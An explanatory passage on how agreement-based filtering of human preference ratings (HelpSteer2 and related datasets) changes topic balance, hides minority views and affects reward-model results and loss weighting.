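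The filter still removes some disagreement about length. It may drop a prompt if one rater gives a long answer a 4 for helpfulness because it is thorough and another gives it a 0 because it is tedious. The prompt stays if both raters find the answer helpful but disagree about how wordy it is.

#### What happens to the mix of topics

Filtering can also change the mix of topics. Wang, Dong and colleagues grouped similar prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from them to make the dataset diverse. Filtering the data later undoes part of that balance if people disagree more about some topics than others.

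Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts, 100 of them on sensitive subjects, and a filter removes 50 of the sensitive prompts and 50 of the others. This removes only 10% of the data, but the share of sensitive prompts falls from 10% to 5.6%. A reward model would have half as many examples of the requests where a badly judged answer is most likely to offend someone.

It is unclear how much HelpSteer2's filter changed the mix of topics, because that depends on the rate of disagreement in each one. The causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified suggest that the filter mostly removed disputes about style, errors and ambiguous prompts. Disputes about safety and refusals were much more common in MultiPref, so the same kind of filter would probably remove more examples of refusals from that dataset.

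Three of the researchers who built HelpSteer2 later worked with Zhang to release the excluded samples, which increased the dataset from about 10,000 pairs to 12,000. Other researchers can now compare training on the filtered and unfiltered versions.

#### A stricter filter that still worked

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues filtered their direct comparisons even more strictly. Three to five people compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (first much better) to 3 (second much better), with no option for a tie. The researchers kept the three most similar answers, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped 10% of pairs because the three answers were more than 2 points apart, and another 22% because the rounded average was 0.

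Together, these rules require the three retained raters to prefer the same response. If they disagree about which is better, their answers can be within 2 points of each other only if each is −1 or 1, and the average then rounds to 0. The 22% therefore includes pairs that people narrowly disagreed about and pairs they would have called a tie if they could.

The result can still hide a large minority. If five people answer −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the three most similar answers are 1, 2 and 2. Their average rounds to 2, so the pair enters the dataset as a clear preference for the second response, although two of the five preferred the first. Agreement rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.878 after both filters, partly because the procedure discards answers like those two.

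A reward model built from this data scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models in October 2024. The researchers then used it to train a chatbot with the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE, and the chatbot ranked first on the Arena Hard test. Agreement filtering can therefore produce a strong model, at least when it leaves enough data. The filters kept 7,118 pairs, about two thirds of the total, whereas the full-agreement rule used by Ali and colleagues kept about 15% of responses.

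These results don't show that filtering helped, because Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report no reward model trained on the unfiltered pairs. RewardBench also scores models on pairs in which one response is designated as better, so it wouldn't show whether the model had become worse at handling contested requests. Gooding and Mansoor's experiment suggests that keeping some contested pairs can help.

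A developer can give contested pairs less weight instead of dropping them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested a loss that does something similar:

loss = −m × log(probability of the preferred response)

Here m is the size of the averaged preference, from 1 to 3, so a pair with m = 3 counts as much as three pairs with m = 1. Weighting pairs this way raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 with ordinary Bradley-Terry training to 92.7 on the same pairs. The researchers had already removed pairs with ratings such as 3, 3 and −1, whose average rounds to 2 and which would have counted two thirds as much as a pair that all three raters scored 3. Their experiment therefore shows that the strength of a preference is useful, but not whether giving disputed pairs less weight works better than removing them.
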